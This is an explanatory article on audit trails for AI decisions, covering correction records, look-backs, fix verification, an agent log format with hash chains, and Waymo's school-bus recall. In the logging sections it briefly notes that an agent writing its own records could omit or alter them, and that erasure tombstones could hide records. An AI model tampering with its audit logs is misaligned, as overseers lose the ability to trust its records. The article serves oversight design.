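# Audit trails that link AI decisions to later corrections, and how fixes are verified

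## What a correction record contains and why a decision log is not enough

An audit trail is a chronological record of decisions and changes from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened. The idea predates AI, and the glossary entry *audit trail* from the US standards institute NIST gives several definitions from computer security, all of which involve reconstructing an event from its beginning to its result. Organisations now let software make or prepare decisions about loans, benefits and medical care. When one of those decisions is wrong, somebody has to find it, work out what caused it, change something and show that the change worked. A correction record is a set of linked entries covering the decision, its error, the cause, the fix and the state of the evidence that the fix works.

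In an invented case, a bank uses software to read payslips and decide on small loans. One applicant earns $2,000 every two weeks, about $4,333 a month. The software mistakes the $2,000 for a month's pay and refuses her, because the bank requires $3,500 a month. Its decision log, which records the input, system version, output and time of each decision, now has this entry: income $2,000, version 3.2, refused, 14 March, 10.42.

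That entry accurately describes what the software did, which was to use $2,000 as the income figure. Anyone who applies the bank's rule to $2,000 will refuse the loan again, so an auditor could read the whole log and find no fault. The error shows only when someone compares the log with the payslip, which nobody can do if the bank kept the extracted figure and threw the payslip away.

Richer logs help, up to a point. *Brain API* (2026) describes a tool for controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and often operate other software. Its developers tested two kinds of record against six questions an auditor might ask. An ordinary log, which gave a verdict on one proposed action and the reasons for any rejection, let an auditor answer two of them. The tool's fuller record let an auditor answer all six, and the developers re-derived ten out of ten decisions from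 it alone. They chose the questions and built the tool, so the score is not very surprising. A more basic limit is that re-deriving a decision, as the bank could do with its refusal, only shows that the system followed its rules.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a similar bank, whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Their proposed audit trail would let investigators look up which version of the chatbot was live, with which instructions and settings, and who had approved it. In many current deployments, they write, this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. The trail gives the order of events but, in their words, "not causal explanation", so the bank would still have to interview staff and study its logs to learn why the customer got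 bad advice.

### The five links

A correction record must contain the information that a decision log lacks and link it to the original decision. A record for the refused loan might look like this.

| Link | Entry in the loan case | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Version 3.2 refused application 4471 on 14 March; payslip attached | Which decision, by which version, on what input? |
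| Error | On 2 April a loan officer read the payslip: income is $4,333 a month, not $2,000 | Was the decision wrong, and by what standard? |
| Cause | The software ignores the pay period on the payslip | What would stop the error, and whom else did it hit? |
| Fix | Version 3.3 reads the pay period; the head of lending approved it on 20 April | What did the bank change, when, and on whose authority? |
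| Verification status | The vendor ran 60 test payslips on 18 April and all passed; no data from use yet | Does the change work, and how does anyone know? |

The error entry needs a standard from outside the system for judging the decision, here a loan officer's own reading of the payslip. Without it, the file holds only a refusal, a complaint and a new software version, and a later reader cannot tell whether the bank was correcting a mistake or making an exception for an unhappy customer.

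The verification status field needs more room than a tick box because it records how far someone has checked the fix, who did so and on what evidence. The same fix could accurately be recorded as "passed" or as "passed the vendor's own test on 60 payslips, no data from use", and a regulator would probably treat those entries quite differently.

The entries must also refer to each other. A bank may well hold all five, with the refusal in the lending system, the complaint in customer services and the test results at the vendor. If the engineers' ticket lacks the application number, someone has to investigate which records belong together. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want shared identifiers across organisations, and entries for each incident that give the time of detection, the person who assessed it, the evidence they consulted and the action taken. A new version of the model should have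 a documented reason, an updated evaluation and an approval that links it to the previous version.

### Putting right one decision, repairing the system, finding the others

The bank now has three jobs. It can give the applicant her loan, which is a decision correction because it puts right the outcome for one person. It can release version 3.3, which is a system fix, meaning a change to the model, code, data or procedure that should stop the error from recurring. It can also search its past refusals for other people who are paid every two weeks, which is a look-back. The bank can finish any one of these jobs without doing the others, so releasing version 3.3 would not compensate the people version 3.2 refused.

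Makers of physical products have long kept the first two jobs separate. *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), published by the Global Harmonization Task Force, a voluntary group of regulators and manufacturers, does this for medical devices (QMS stands for quality management system). It defines a correction as eliminating a detected failure to meet a requirement, and a corrective action as eliminating the cause of that failure. One of its examples shows that correction depends on the first link. Several research reports lack the name of a supplier. If staff can trace the supplier by other means, they correct the reports and also investigate the procedure that allowed the omission. If they cannot trace the supplier in any of the cases, they can only investigate the procedure for the time being. Similarly, a bank that has lost its payslips can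 still repair the software, but it cannot tell which refusals to reverse.

The nuclear industry has more careful terms for the look-back. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has an inspection procedure, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), that requires two searches after a significant problem. The "extent of condition" search looks for other places where the same faulty condition exists, such as other applicants whose payslips the software misread in the same way. The "extent of cause" search looks for other places where the underlying cause may be at work. If the bank's credit-card department uses the same payslip reader, its decisions belong in this search even if no card customer has complained. In the procedure's example, staff find the causes of a misaligned safety injection system and realise that the fire suppression system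 uses the same tagging and alignment method.

A calculation error in Wells Fargo's underwriting tool, which was ordinary software and not AI, led the US bank to refuse, or fail to offer, easier mortgage terms to customers who qualified for them. The error began in 2010 and the bank fixed it in late 2015, but the fix did not help customers who had already lost their homes. In 2018, the bank estimated that the error had affected about 625 customers, about 400 of whom had lost their homes, and set aside $8 million for them, as Fox Business reported in *Wells Fargo*.

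The bank then widened its review and found a related calculation error, WFAE (2018), a public radio station, reported that November, and the count rose to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. According to Fortune (2018), errors continued until 30 April 2018, when new controls took effect, so a related fault had persisted for two and a half years after the first repair. A look-back helps find people to compensate, and it also tests the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can make the look-back fail, too. If the loan bank wrongly blames a smudged scan for its error, it will search for smudged scans and contact the wrong people.

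### Checking a fix before release and after it

Verification is a check, usually before release, that a fix does what its specification requires. An effectiveness check comes after release and uses field data to find out whether the error has stopped or become rarer. The Global Harmonization Task Force tells manufacturers to do both. One way it gives to verify a fix is to recreate the conditions that would produce the fault and confirm that the fault does not occur. The manufacturer then gathers data over a period of time and restarts the investigation if the fix did not work.

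For the bank, verification means running version 3.3 on two-weekly payslips before any customer depends on it. The effectiveness check is harder to design. The number of complaints is not very informative, since most people who are refused never learn what income the software used. It would be better for loan officers to draw 200 refusals at random each month, read the payslips by hand and compare the error rate with the rate before the change. The NRC asks its inspectors to confirm that the plant operator has set measures of success for all the corrective actions it has specified. If measures aren't set in advance, it is easy to choose whichever figure has improved.

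A fix can pass verification and still fail in use. The vendor may have tested it on payslips from one payroll company, while half the bank's applicants are paid through another. Or the specification may be wrong, so the software meets it exactly and still misreads incomes.

Both checks have to test for the original fault and for regressions, which are faults that a change introduces or old faults that return. Suppose version 3.3 treats every payslip that covers about half a month as two-weekly pay. Some employers pay twice a month, which makes 24 payments a year instead of 26. An applicant who receives $1,650 twice a month earns $3,300 a month, which is below the bank's limit. Version 3.3 multiplies $1,650 by 26, divides by 12, gets $3,575 and approves the loan. The original fault is gone, but nobody will complain about the new one until the borrower misses a payment. *Corrective and Preventive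 Action Basics* (Tartal, 2014) taught manufacturers a US medical-device rule, since changed, that required a corrective action to be effective and not to adversely affect the finished device.

Automated tests or human reviewers can do the checking. An automated test is a small program that feeds the system a prepared input and compares the output with an expected answer. In human review, a person examines a decision or a fix and can reject it. Either method can mistakenly accept a bad fix or reject a good one.

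A bad fix passes an automated test when the test doesn't include the cases the fix gets wrong. For example, 60 payslips from people paid every two weeks will never expose a fault in how the software handles twice-a-month pay. The test can also fail a good fix if the expected answer is too narrow, such as when it must be "4333.33" and the software returns "4,333". Human reviewers can make the same mistake. A loan officer might double a two-weekly payment of $2,000 to get a monthly income of $4,000, then mark the correct $4,333 as wrong.

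One reason human reviewers accept bad fixes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should not. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) lists it among the matters that the EU AI Act's article on human oversight covers. What the reviewer sees probably matters a good deal too. The trade publication TechTarget notes that a person who signs off on an AI-supported decision may have seen only the summary, score or shortlist that the software presented, and that such oversight "can become a rubber stamp". A log entry that reads "approved by loan officer" doesn't show whether the officer opened the payslip or only glanced at the extracted figure.

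Careful studies of oversight try to keep reviewers from favouring a version because they know it was properly corrected. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which concerns clinical AI, reviewers see four versions of what the AI did after making an error, each following a different kind of intervention. The versions are unlabelled and in random order, and reviewers have only the evidence that was available at the time of the decision. They rate whether the original error persists in each version and whether a new, unrelated problem has appeared. Few organisations will do all this for every fix, but the bank could easily hide the version number from the loan officers.

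### Why learned models make all of this harder

If the payslip reader is a conventional program, an engineer can usually find the line that ignores the pay period, change it and run the same payslip again. A learned model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from training on examples, so no single line contains the rule.

A language model's outputs can vary between runs. The model writes in small units called tokens, choosing each one after computing a probability for every candidate. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice, and at zero the model should always take the most probable token. Yet the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, notes that commercial services give varying answers even at zero. Part of the reason, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), is that servers process many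 users' requests in batches, and the results of the arithmetic can differ slightly depending on the batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such variation on several types of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model will therefore tend to read a clear payslip the same way each time, but it may read an ambiguous one, the kind that leads to complaints, differently between runs.

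A passed test is therefore weaker evidence that a fix worked. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, an unrepaired system passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that appears one time in ten, a single rerun passes 90% of the time without a fix. Twenty runs in a row still pass 12% of the time, and it takes 44 to bring the figure below 1%. Some differences between runs don't matter, though. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues for checking whether the variation alters a property that matters to the process. The bank can ignore changes in the wording of a refusal letter, but not a change in the income figure.

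A decision log may also fail to identify the system that made a decision if its version field holds only the model's name. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that providers may replace a model without changing its name, so outputs can differ even though the customer has changed nothing. An error can then disappear between the complaint and the investigation without anyone fixing it.

Investigators also often have to infer the cause of a failure. A conventional program tends to stop with an error message where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that is noticed only when later steps fail. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automated methods find the decisive error, which it defines as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one case,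 an agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent makes the decisive error at step 16 by overlooking an entry in the table, and the wrong total appears at step 19.

Their method, the best of the eight they compared, found the exact step in at most 52.7% of 184 failed runs from one collection. It reached 80.3% on 300 runs from a second collection, in which researchers had planted errors. The methods had the recorded steps, so missing logs do not explain the misses. The gap between the collections may mean that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, but the collections also differ in other ways.

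It is sensible to treat the cause as a hypothesis and test it. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes one such method, DoVer, which modifies an intermediate state of a failed run and checks whether the failure goes away. The bank could supply the pay period by hand and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. That would be decent evidence about this applicant, but it would not yet meet the NRC's standard for a root cause, whose removal must also prevent similar problems. The NRC's procedure also lists common mistakes in causal analysis, including renaming the effect and calling it the cause. "The model misread the payslip" makes this mistake. For learned models, the cause entry therefore needs its own evidence and a statement of how uncertain it is.

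Finally, a change can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault. Training adjusts numbers that the model uses for many tasks, so a model that has learned to handle two-weekly pay may become worse at reading pension letters. Rerunning the payslips from the complaint will not reveal this. The bank has to compare the old and new versions across the whole range of the model's work, and it should keep the comparison as part of the verification status. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes a record for such comparisons. It contains the tolerance (how much worse the new model may be), the confidence level, the verdict, the number of labelled examples behind it and a table of results by subgroup. A third party can recompute the verdict from the logged figures. The bank should read the subgroup table first. If pension letters make up 2% of applications and the new version misreads half of them,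 overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, and the new version would pass with a tolerance of two points.

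## A log format for AI agents, and how to attach a correction to it

A correction record has to refer to the decision it corrects, which is easier when systems log their decisions in the same format. Sharif (2026) complains in *Agent Audit Trail* that each vendor of AI agents uses its own format, and proposes a common one with the EU AI Act's logging requirements in mind.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards. Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI wants it to become a standard, but the IETF has not adopted it. When the first version appeared in March, the IETF's status page listed it as an individual draft outside all its publication streams. Version 01 came out on 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite such a draft except as work in progress.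 Kühlewind (2026), working on the same problem, asked in May for an IETF working group on auditing agents in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and listed a data model for records among the things still to be created. The field names below may therefore change or disappear, but any format will have to deal with the same problems.

Every record in the draft has twelve mandatory fields.

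| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `record_id` | A unique identifier for the record |
| `timestamp` | When the event happened |
| `agent_id` | Which agent acted |
| `agent_version` | The version of the agent's software |
| `session_id` | The session, a bounded run of work by one agent |
| `action_type` | One of seven kinds, including a tool call, a decision and an error |
| `action_detail` | Particulars that depend on the kind of action |
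| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | How well others can verify the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| `parent_record_id` | The identifier of the record just before this one |
| `prev_hash` | A code computed from the record just before this one |
| `record_phase` | Whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action |

The identifier of the language model, the policy behind a decision and a code computed from the input are optional fields, although an investigator would probably want them first. The outcome field can also be misleading. "Denied" means a policy or authorisation check blocked something the agent was trying to do. If an agent wrongly rejects a customer's refund request and nothing stops it, the decision would naturally be logged as type "reject" with the outcome "success", because the agent did what it intended.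 A search for failed or denied actions would miss the error.

The draft has no field for a later correction, the cause of an error or the result of verifying a fix. The closest is `human_override`, which records a reason and the action the agent would have taken without the person's intervention, so it suits interventions made at the time. The error type is for technical problems such as a timeout or a failed login. A configuration change has its own event, but nothing links it to the decision that prompted it. Other designs have a similar gap. The event types in Microsoft's *Audit and Compliance*, the documentation of a toolkit for governing agents, include blocked tool calls and policy violations but no corrections. Another draft filed with the IETF, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, is meant to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, all of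 which come before anyone finds an error.

### How the hash chain works

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. SHA-256, the function in the draft, produces 256 bits, which the log writes as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same code, while a change to one character gives a completely different one. Sharif uses this to tie each record to the one before it:

1. Take the complete previous record, including any optional fields.
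2. Put it into a canonical form. The draft stores records as JSON, a text format of names and values, and two programs can write the same values in a different order or with different spacing. The texts would then have different hashes, so a published scheme fixes the order and the spacing.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the result.
4. Write that hash into the `prev_hash` field of the new record.

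The hash stored in record *N* is prev_hash(*N*) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(*N* − 1)))), where JCS is the canonicalisation scheme and hex writes the hash as 64 hexadecimal characters. In the first record of a session, the prev_hash field is empty.

Suppose a session has five records and someone changes "refused" to "approved" in the second. The second record's hash no longer matches the value stored in the third. The forger can update that value, but this changes the third record's hash, so the fourth no longer matches, and so on to the end. Anyone who controls the whole log can recompute all the hashes, which takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond per record, according to the draft's figures.

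The draft has two defences against such a rewrite. When a session ends, the software combines all the hashes into a single session hash, and the log's owner can store a copy somewhere the forger cannot reach. The software may also sign each record. It hashes the record without its signature field and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key can recompute hashes but cannot produce valid signatures.

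Signatures are optional, and their value depends on who holds the key. At the two lowest trust levels, an agent may write its own records, and Sharif acknowledges that the agent could omit or alter them. From L2 upwards, he recommends that a separate component write them, such as a gateway that sees the agent's traffic. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a third draft filed with the IETF, specifies that the log's operator always signs, so an agent cannot forge its own audit trail.

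Each chain covers one session, and the draft forbids branches. A customer's complaint usually arrives days after the session has closed, so a correction cannot go in the original chain. It needs its own log that refers to the decision by `record_id`.

### A wrong refusal and its correction in five records

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Until 31 August, policy RP-7 gave customers 14 days after delivery to request a refund. RP-8 replaced it on 1 September and gives them 30 days. On 9 September, a customer asks by chat to return a kettle that arrived 21 days earlier, and the agent refuses because it read the old policy, RP-7.

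The shop keeps the agent's log in the draft's format and adds a correction log with its own hash chain. The entries below omit the hashes and shorten the identifiers. The "about" line, which the draft lacks, lists the earlier entries that each correction concerns.

```
R1  DECISION, 9 September, 10:42
    actor:      refund agent 4.1, model build 0715,
                policy index 118, chat
    content:    order 88213, refund refused, day 21
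    evidence:   order record; RP-7 as retrieved (copy P-311)

R2  ERROR REPORT, 11 September, 15:05
    about:      R1
    actor:      case worker CW-12
    content:    refusal wrong, RP-8 allows 30 days;
                refund paid today
    evidence:   text of RP-8; courier's date, 19 August

R3  CAUSE FINDING, 14 September, 11:30
    about:      R1, R2
    actor:      engineer EN-4
    content:    publishing job 2.3 adds new policies to the
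                index and leaves the old ones there
    evidence:   index 118 holds RP-7 and RP-8;
                20 reruns with RP-7 alone: 20 refusals;
                20 reruns with RP-8 alone: 20 approvals

R4  FIX, 15 September, 09:00
    about:      R3
    actor:      engineer EN-4
    authority:  head of customer service, change rule CR-2
    content:    publishing job 2.4 deletes replaced policies;
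                chat index 118 becomes 119
    evidence:   change ticket 771; listing of index 119

R5  VERIFICATION, 16 September, 14:20
    about:      R4
    actor:      tester TE-9, who did not work on the fix
    status:     verified for chat
    evidence:   40 past requests from days 15 to 30,
                rerun on index 119: 40 correct
    not tested: email
```

R1 includes the policy index version because the fix leaves the agent at version 4.1. A log with only the mandatory version field would show the same version before and after the fix. This case supports Ojewale and colleagues' recommendation that organisations version prompts and search indexes and record a person and a time for every change.

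Once R3 exists, the shop can run the look-back:

```
SELECT record_id, order_id, channel
FROM   decisions
WHERE  result = 'refused'
  AND  policy_ref = 'RP-7'
  AND  decided_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND  days_since_delivery BETWEEN 15 AND 30;
```

The query returns every refusal since 1 September that cites RP-7 and falls between days 15 and 30, where the two policies differ. Suppose it returns 64 refusals, 58 from chat and 6 from email. Some of these may have been justified, for example because the goods were damaged, so a case worker has to read each one. EN-4 replaced only the chat index, and the six email refusals suggest that the email system has the same fault.

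The draft alone would not support this query. The policy reference is optional, and without it the shop would have to read every refusal from days 15 to 30. The draft also bans raw inputs from the log, so the shop would have to get the delivery dates from another system and match them by the record's identifier. Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the log: a database that staff can search and an append-only store, preferably run by someone else. The operator should compare the copies regularly, such as hourly or daily.

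### Why corrections are additions

Changing "refused" to "approved" in R1 after paying the refund would break the hash chain, and it would be a bad idea even without one. The entry would falsely record that agent 4.1 approved the refund, the agent's error rate would look lower than it was, and the look-back would no longer return the case. The shop would also need the original entry if R2 turned out to be wrong, for instance because the courier did deliver the kettle in July. US rules on electronic records for medical products also forbid changes that obscure earlier entries.

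One drawback of appending is that although R2 links to R1, a link to R2 cannot be added to R1 without changing R1's hash. Someone who opens only R1 will see the refusal but not that the shop paid two days later. Software therefore has to search the correction log for later entries about a decision every time it displays that decision.

The status of a fix works the same way. On 28 September, CW-12 finds an email refusal from two days earlier that cites RP-7. She appends R6, with the status "reopened", a link to R5 and the new refusal as evidence. R5 is unchanged and still accurate, because 40 chat requests did pass on 16 September. The latest status entry gives the case's current status. An engineer then appends a finding that the email system searches its own copy of the index, which the fix did not change. The cause recorded in R3 was correct, but R4 was incomplete. The case now needs another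 fix, another verification and a second look-back to cover refusals made since the first one.

It helps to decide in advance what is enough to reopen a case. Here, one refusal that cites an expired policy is enough, because the fix should have made that impossible. If a fix only makes a fault rarer, the shop needs a threshold, such as more than two errors in a monthly sample of 200. People who have finished a ticket have a reason to leave it closed, so any case worker should probably be able to reopen a case, and only someone who did not write the fix should be able to mark it as verified.

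### What an entry for human review should contain

The draft records little about what a reviewer did. `human_override` identifies the person, preferably by role or pseudonym, and gives a free-text reason. When an agent passes a case to a person, the escalation record can include a hash of the material the agent sent. The hash can later show what the reviewer received, but not whether they read any of it.

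A more useful entry would list what the reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer did not read. For R2, it might read: "Opened the order record, RP-8 and the courier's page; 6 minutes; did not read the chat." Skipping the chat is harmless if the only issue is the number of days, but it would matter a good deal if the customer had told the agent there that the kettle was already broken.

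A long review time is weak evidence of a careful review, since the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch. Very short times are more informative. If one person closes all 64 cases from the look-back in 20 minutes, each gets about 19 seconds, which may be enough to compare two dates but is hardly enough to judge photographs of damaged goods. The software should log review times and opened files automatically, because reviewers who have to fill in these fields by hand will soon paste the same sentence into every case.

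People are most likely to skip recording what a reviewer did not check, but in the refund case this was the most valuable part of the record. R5 lists email as untested. If a dashboard had displayed this, somebody might have run the missing test before more customers were wrongly refused.

### Other ways to record a change

*PROV-DM*, from the web standards body W3C, is a general vocabulary for recording where things come from. It describes entities, such as documents, the activities that use or produce them, and the agents responsible, who may be people, organisations or software. A revision is an entity derived from an earlier one that keeps substantial content from it, so RP-8 is a revision of RP-7. An invalidation marks when an entity is destroyed or expires, after which nobody can use it. In one of W3C's examples, a two-for-one beer offer becomes invalid at the end of happy hour, even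 though the voucher may still exist.

RP-7 was in a similar state on 9 September, when the rule had lapsed but its text was still in the index. W3C's *PROV Constraints* requires every use of an entity to come before its invalidation. An entry recording that the agent used rule RP-7 after it expired would break this constraint, even though it describes the error quite well. The shop can avoid the problem by treating the stored text and the rule in force as separate entities and recording that the agent used the text. Even without this change, a standard check may not detect the conflict. W3C ignores clock times when checking the order of events, because clocks can differ between sources, and only allows applications to flag times that look inconsistent.

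The shop can also use the constraint for a broader look-back, comparing the time of each decision with the expiry date of the policy it cites instead of searching for RP-7 by name. This would find decisions based on an outdated warranty policy even if no customer has complained. The NRC calls this kind of search extent of cause.

W3C defines no attributes specific to revisions, so a bare revision entry records that one version replaced another but not why. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* requires government agencies to provide end-to-end auditability for their AI systems. Its suggested measures include recording the system's version and who modified the system, under what authority and why. R4 likewise records its actor, its authority and a link to the cause.

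The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard* requires auditability but does not strictly require those details. It lists the measures under "may include", and such explanatory notes are mandatory only where the standard specifies so. The standard also excludes automated decision-making but covers AI products for administrative decisions, so an agency could reasonably be unsure whether a particular system falls under it.

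The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, from June 2026, adds that a human should be accountable for decisions that agents make. R1 lists only software as its actor, so it would need another line to name that person. PROV has a relation for this, delegation, in which one agent acts on behalf of another that keeps some responsibility for the result. The shop could record that the refund agent acted on behalf of the head of customer service.

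### The limits of hashes, replays and full logs

A hash chain can show that someone altered a record, but not that the record was true when it was written. If a bug had made R1 cite RP-8, the chain would have protected the false citation too. The chain also can't show that the log is complete. An action that the agent never logs leaves no gap, because the next record takes the hash of the last one written. Someone can also delete a whole session without breaking any other chain, and only a session hash stored elsewhere would reveal the deletion.

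Sharif argues that an independent recording component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. This is true of a gateway program, but the company running it may well have one, especially when it faces claims for compensation. An outside auditor is a better keeper of the append-only copy, and can also compare the log with records the agent does not control, such as bank payments and the emails customers received.

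Recording a decision also does not guarantee that it can be reproduced. To rerun the kettle request, the shop needs the original chat, the model build, its settings and index 118. The draft stores hashes of inputs and outputs, which can confirm that a saved copy is the right one but cannot recreate a lost copy. Even with all of these, a language model may answer differently the second time, and a harmless change of wording would change the output hash. R1 could therefore be true even if a rerun ended in an approval, and a refusal would not prove that the agent had read RP-7 on 9 September. The stored copy P-311 is much better evidence of that. The reruns in R3 are still useful because they show how the system tends to behave with each policy.

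All this evidence consists of records about people, and more detailed records conflict more with privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. To address this, the draft requires the log to store hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs. An operator that needs the originals must keep them in a separate system with access controls. The erasure duty then applies to that system, and once the shop deletes the chat and the order record, nobody can check R2 against them.

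A hash can also reveal its input if the input is short enough to guess, though Sharif is right that nobody can work back from a hash to a long chat. The draft requires a hash of the parameters that an agent sends to a tool. If the only parameter is a five-digit order number, there are 100,000 possibilities, and a computer can try them all in about a second at the draft's figure of 0.01 milliseconds per hash. Sharif tells operators to identify records that contain personal data "even in hashed form".

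For an erasure request, the draft replaces the record with a tombstone, keeping its identifier, time and place in the chain and deleting the rest. The next record still holds the original's hash, so the tombstone stores that hash too, and checking software accepts the mismatch. Someone with write access could therefore replace an embarrassing record with a tombstone and cite the GDPR, and the chain would still pass the check. An auditor would see the deletion but would need the customer's request to tell whether it was genuine. The shop should keep proof that a valid request arrived, without the personal details, and log who approved the deletion. It also has to follow the links between records, because R2 may repeat the data erased from R1.

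## Waymo's school-bus recall: a documented fix followed by further violations

The bank and shop examples were invented, but Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, has a real correction record in public files. In autumn 2025, its driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo found a cause, changed the software and reported the change to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, but its cars later passed more stopped school buses.

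Waymo owns its cars and carries out recalls by updating them wirelessly. Federal law requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA of a safety defect even if they have already repaired it, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explained after an earlier case. These notices are a kind of correction record, and NHTSA publishes them.

### The recall report, link by link

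Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on 10 December 2025. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles, and most of the report's contents fit the five links of a correction record. The stop arm in the table is the stop sign that folds out from the side of a school bus.

| Link | What Waymo reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm | The place, the vehicle and an incident number |
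| Error | Cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus drove on too early; 12 citations (traffic tickets) between 25 September and 14 November | A list of events, and how many stopped buses the cars met |
| Cause | A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do | The evidence for this diagnosis |
| Fix | A hotfix (an urgent update outside the normal schedule), deployed from 5 to 17 November | Details of the "other enhancements" in the same release |
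| Verification status | "Following successful validation" | The tests, the pass mark, the testers and the results |

The report's best entry explains the cause. Before the trouble started, Waymo had already programmed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The August release, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars made predictions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The fault was a regression caused by a new component interacting with an old feature that engineers had not necessarily touched.

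This diagnosis explains why the fault began when it did. Engineers can easily test it by replaying the same scene with the old and new prediction methods. Waymo may well have done that, but didn't mention it in its report. Waymo also put the explanation under the description of the defect and left the form's field for the cause blank, so anyone comparing recalls by that field would miss it.

Waymo found the 22 September event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses, and the company later determined that the September event was the first known case. Like the bank, Waymo looked back at past cases, but for a different purpose. It could not reverse a decision to pass a bus, so the old cases were useful mainly for counting events and testing the diagnosis.

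On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped for a school bus and then turned across the front of it, close to children getting off. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The recall report doesn't include a city or incident number, so an outsider can't tell whether Waymo's first known event was the Atlanta one or another on the same day.

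The count of 12 citations is also hard to reconcile with other counts. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by 20 November, and that Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Some of these violations may not have led to a citation, and some may have come after 14 November. Waymo may also have attributed some to other causes. If so, it already knew of violations that the hotfix was not designed to prevent.

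Waymo mentions verification only in the phrase "Following successful validation", without specifying whether it tested in simulation, on a closed track or on public roads, how many bus encounters the tests included, or what counted as success. The testing may have been thorough, but the form has no field for these details and a company has little reason to volunteer them. Even thorough tests before release can miss faults, as they do with language models. The other enhancements also mean that if violations fell after November, nobody outside Waymo could say which change caused the drop.

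A week before the recall report, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the information that the report lacks. The twelve numbered requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) cover every relevant test and simulation, with the criteria and results, and the software version in each incident. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and what part remote human helpers play in deciding whether a car may pass one.

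### Violations after the fix

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo assured the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five of the 19 violations had come after that assurance. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

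The five violations alone can't support that conclusion. The rollout ended on 17 November, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have had the old software. Knowing which software version each car was running would settle the question. Waymo's assurance was also premature, because many of its cars probably lacked the update when the company wrote the letter.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The company said the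 updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Checking this claim requires comparing the number of violations per bus encounter before and after the updates.

In early December, the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

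This isn't very surprising, because a short test can easily miss a rare fault, as with reruns of a language model. A fault that appears in one of every 200 encounters would go undetected in a hundred staged encounters 61% of the time. A parking lot also lacks most of the traffic found on a street, and the fault in the recall report depended on how the car predicted the behaviour of other road users.

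School Transportation News reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, up five in the eight weeks after the letter. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of those weeks were school holidays. At the letter's average of 1.5 violations a week, eight weeks of school would produce 12. If violations occur independently at that rate, the chance of five or fewer is only about 2%, which suggests the rate fell. But if three of the eight weeks were holidays, the expected number is 7.5, and the chance of five or fewer is 24% even with no improvement.

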